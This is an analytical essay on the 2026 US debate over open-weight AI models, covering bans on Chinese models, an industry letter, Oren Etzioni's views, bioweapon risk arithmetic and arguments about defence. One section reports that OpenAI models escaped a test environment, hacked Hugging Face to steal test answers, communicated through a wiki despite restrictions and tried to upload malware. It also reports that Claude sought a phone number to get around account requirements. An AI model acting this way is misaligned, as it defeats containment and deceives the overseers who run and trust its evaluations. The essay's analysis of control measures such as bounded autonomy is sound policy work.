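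Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most of it never compared the risk from open models with the risk from existing tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. Kapoor and colleagues did not claim that the marginal risk is always low. Their argument therefore supports requiring a baseline, but gives little reason to assume that a particular release is safe. Etzioni's question about the fanfare is similar, but he does not appear to have made the marginal-risk argument himself.

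The reply works better for text than for images. People have always been able to write lies, so a text generator mainly saves a propagandist time and wages. Making a realistic sexual picture of a particular person used to take photo-editing skill, but an image generator with its filters removed lets someone with no skill make hundreds. A closed service can refuse such requests and ban the users who make them, while someone with a downloaded model can work in private and fine-tune it on photographs of the victim. Detection and disclosure don't undo the harm, because the picture hurts the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake.

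Defenders of a new open image model can argue that capable ones are already available, so another adds little risk. That may be true if the new model is no better than earlier ones, but those models are available because of earlier decisions to release them, which nobody can undo.

VKTR's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* lists Etzioni among the signatories of a February 2024 letter on deepfakes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024), the signatories wanted criminal penalties for people who make and spread harmful deepfakes, which fits his preference for regulating uses. They also wanted the law to require developers to prevent their products from being used to make harmful deepfakes. A developer that has published an image generator's weights cannot try to comply by screening requests, as the developer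 of a closed one can, so a strict version of this requirement would rule out many open image models. Etzioni does not seem to have said whether he would accept that result.

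## Open weights, China and AI safety in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and the American debate about open weights turned to whether the government should ban some of them. The venture capital firm Foundation Capital wrote in its essay *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push that month to ban Chinese models.

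Washington had already restricted some closed models in June, when it barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced ones, as Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* recounts. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that export controls work only on something that stays in one place, and that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai had made comparable models available to anyone at about the same time. To show how far the ability to hack had spread, Transformer cited a UK AI Security Institute test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber-attack in two of ten tries and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three. Both are closed models, so the test is not evidence that the Chinese models were comparable.

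### Dean Ball and the industry letter

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against a world of open weights. He said, among other things, that free models will eliminate the investment needed to reach the frontier, and that China's practice of giving models away is partly an instance of "the normal Chinese strategy of aggressive exports".

In reply to the first argument, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that free substitutes are little threat if customers keep paying for the best models. If customers switch, they have decided the best models aren't worth the price, which is ordinary competition.

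The dilemma leaves out timing. Suppose a model costs $600 million to develop and earns $100 million a month until someone offers an equivalent for free. The developer breaks even if its lead lasts six months but loses half its money if the lead lasts three, even though customers valued the model the whole time. Ball can therefore hold both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will deprive it of investment. Whether they will depends on how long the lead lasts and how many customers would stay for the service and support.

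Truth on the Market finds the trade argument more plausible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of it when he warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". A ban on trade grounds would cover Chinese models whether or not they were dangerous, but not dangerous American ones.

The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying from closed models.

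The letter was first signed by 25 organisations, and the total soon passed 200. OpenAI and Google signed the day after it appeared. Both sell closed models, so they evidently don't expect open weights to ruin their businesses. Anthropic did not sign and published its own statement.

AI2 is not among the signatories either, and no explanation from the institute has turned up. Only organisations signed, so Etzioni's opinion cannot be inferred from the absence of his name. Interconnects, the newsletter of former AI2 researcher Nathan Lambert, did sign.

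The government's intentions remained unclear through the summer. Interconnects expected it to ban or indefinitely delay the most capable open models. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The same month, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argued that policies impeding American open-weight developers would be the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI.

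### How far behind open models are

Both Ball's argument and the safety argument depend on how quickly open models catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August, put the best open-weight model about six months behind the best closed ones. According to the essay, the gap had held for several years and would probably last.

According to press coverage that Interconnects quoted in July, models from DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals were substantially better than the other open models then available, so a ban on Chinese weights would have left Americans with weaker open models.

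Astral Codex Ten is neutral on open weights. The essay argues that if the big companies learned to control their own models, those models would stay ahead of any rogue open one, which would limit the danger of a takeover. It adds that nobody yet knows how to align AI, or make it reliably do what people want. A shorter lead would weaken the argument but not overturn it. The argument also applies only to takeover, since a criminal could use any model good enough for the crime, even if better ones exist.

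### Etzioni on China

Etzioni takes Chinese AI seriously and distrusts the Chinese government's ambitions. In early 2026 he told GeekWire that the stereotype of Chinese AI work as derivative was no longer true. His team at AI2 had tracked papers at the leading AI conferences and found that the Chinese ones were increasing in both number and quality, and he saw the same trend in open-source models. "I'm actually a China hawk", he said, but he thought it would be a mistake to underestimate the country.

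Those remarks don't show what he would do about Kimi K3, because a China hawk could want either to ban Chinese weights or to pay for American ones good enough to replace them. His most recent article on the rivalry, *The missing half of Trump's AI strategy* (Etzioni, 2026), appeared in the Washington Examiner on 5 July. It calls Trump's challenge to the industry to compete worldwide with better products "a healthy start". Its opening is about trade, specifically the two governments' blacklists of each other's companies, and doesn't mention open weights.

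Etzioni has less sympathy for the American companies on distillation. In *An opinionated glossary of AI*, he noted that most of them forbid it in their terms of service, and he mocked OpenAI for accusing DeepSeek of it, calling this "a bold position for a company that trained on the whole internet without asking". The joke undercuts one complaint against Chinese developers, but it is not an argument for letting Americans use Chinese models. No statement by Etzioni for or against banning or restricting open weights has been found.

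### The summer's breaches and "bounded autonomy"

Etzioni's fullest recent statement on safety came after several AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) describes hundreds of agents at work. It adds that other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and that some attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious software.

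In his GeekWire column of 7 August, Etzioni called this the "Murphy's Law of AI", meaning that anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong. Each system had a goal, and breaking in was the shortest route to a high score. Anthropic's Claude, for example, needed an account with a software registry for its exercise. Creating the account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so Claude tried several ways to get one. Etzioni wrote that such behavior requires only "an imperfect boundary and a scoreboard", not superintelligence.

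Etzioni doesn't think better alignment will solve the problem. People disagree about what a model should be aligned to, and even rare failures add up when enough people use a model. A model that follows its rules in 99.9% of five million daily tasks still breaks them 5,000 times a day.

Etzioni prefers "bounded autonomy", which means limiting what an agent can access, regardless of its goals. The operator sets the limits in advance and enforces them with software that the model doesn't control. He compares this to a circuit breaker, which cuts the power whatever caused the surge. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. Under bounded autonomy, the operator would have disconnected Claude from the internet.

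Etzioni's arithmetic applies to barriers too. A barrier that fails once in a thousand attempts also fails 5,000 times in five million. However, engineers can test barriers separately and put one behind another, and two independent barriers with that failure rate would both fail only about five times in five million. But an agent that searches for weaknesses may find a way past both, and OpenAI's models got out of an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. Etzioni also admits that limits have drawbacks. The AI Security Institute gave its test agents internet access because it couldn't otherwise measure what they could do.

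He returned to the subject in October, after a video debate for the New York Post with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who fears that AI will escape human control. In *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) reported that they disagreed about whether the OpenAI breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

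### When the operator means harm

In the August column, Etzioni complains that alignment does nothing about people who remove a model's safety training or who "run open weights that never had a constitution". (A constitution here is a set of written principles, like the one Anthropic uses to train Claude.) The complaint applies equally to bounded autonomy, but he doesn't discuss that in the column, so the reasoning in the next three paragraphs is not his.

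Bounded autonomy suits open weights well when the operator is honest. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can cut the model off from the internet and give it access to only one folder of records. Because the hospital owns the machines, it can check these limits itself instead of trusting a supplier's assurance. But the operator is responsible for setting the limits, so they don't protect people from a criminal, who would run the same model without them.

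Other people can still put limits on their own systems. A bank can restrict what any outside program may do to an account without knowing which model is behind it, just as Etzioni's circuit breaker works whatever the cause of the surge. These limits protect against harm that has to pass through a defended system, but not against a model that explains to its user how to make a pathogen, because the model only produces text. Someone would have to stop the user later, perhaps when he ordered the materials. Etzioni's own example of a guardrail, in the glossary, is a model's refusal to explain how to make a bioweapon, and the user of an open model can train that refusal away.

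His distrust of self-regulation is also in tension with letting developers decide what to release. If companies can't regulate themselves, it is hard to see why a company alone should decide that its weights are safe to publish, especially when it can't reverse the decision. Etzioni could reconcile this distrust with his older rule of regulating applications but not research by treating the publication of a powerful model as an application, but he does not appear to have said so.

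### The case for restriction

Biological weapons provide the strongest argument for keeping some weights closed. One estimate, posted on an online forum, puts the toll at about 100,000 deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make them. The figure is conditional on models being able to give that much help. It is also an average over possible futures, since a successful attack would be rare and might kill a great many people at once. A simple version of the calculation is:

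Expected deaths per year = A × P × D

A is the number of serious attempts each year, P is the chance that an open model turns a failed attempt into a successful one, and D is the number of deaths in a successful attack. Ten attempts a year, a chance of one in a thousand and ten million deaths per attack would give 100,000 deaths a year. These inputs are only illustrative, and nobody has good data on any of them. Changing P to one in ten thousand would lower the result to 10,000, and changing it to one in a hundred would raise it to a million.

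P is the hardest to estimate. It measures marginal risk, so it excludes what an amateur could learn from textbooks or by tricking a closed model. It also depends on how much of the difficulty lies in laboratory skill, which written advice may not teach. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 100,000, but they don't show that the true number is small. Even 10,000 expected deaths a year would be a great harm to accept in exchange for cheaper software and easier research.

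Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a government safety review has no force if developers may publish models that fail it, so the review must be backed by a ban on releasing such models, including those with open weights. It also argues that users' ability to remove an open model's safeguards doesn't excuse leaving them out, since users can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, and nobody treats that as a reason to omit them.

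The usual objection to a ban is that it can't work. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication and that an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. This is a strong argument against banning a model that is already in circulation or that a Chinese company is about to publish. It is a weaker argument against a review before release, which could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model. A government could also regulate the companies that rent out computers. The largest open models need powerful servers that few amateurs own, so many people who wanted to misuse one would have to rent. Smaller models will probably catch up in time, so this would only delay misuse.

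### Defence, scrutiny and power

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face reportedly used GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai had released in June, in its response to the July breach. A reader on Astral Codex Ten quoted Zvi Mowshowitz as writing that the attack moved too fast for people to handle and that Hugging Face could hope to keep up only by using its own AI. A downloaded model suits this work because the victim can run it without sending confidential records to another company, and no supplier can block an analyst for pasting in malicious code.

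The attackers in this case were closed models belonging to OpenAI, which supports the letter's claim that closed models are not safe by default. But the case also exposes a weakness in the letter's argument that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. If open models are about six months behind, a defender who relies on them may face an attacker with better tools. Giving trusted defenders special access to the best closed models would address that gap more directly. The argument about defense is weaker still for biology, because a company can fix a software flaw within hours of finding it, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

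The next reply is that open weights allow outside scrutiny. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out that anyone can test openly released weights, including American security researchers and government evaluators, and that the United States would lose this visibility into the strongest Chinese models if it banned them. This is a good reason to let researchers study Kimi K3 even if the government bars it from sensitive uses. The signatories of the July letter go further and say that many teams can find and fix vulnerabilities, as programmers do with open-source software. The comparison holds for honest users, who will install the corrected version, but someone who wants the flaw can keep the old copy.

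The letter's last major argument is that a few closed models would become "single points of failure" and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. The June order on Anthropic's models is good evidence for this, since foreign customers lost a service because of a decision in Washington. Nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from them. But open weights spread power less evenly than the letter implies. Kimi K3's users can keep running the version they have without Moonshot's permission, but few organisations can afford to train a model like it, so users still depend on Moonshot or a competitor to publish the next one.
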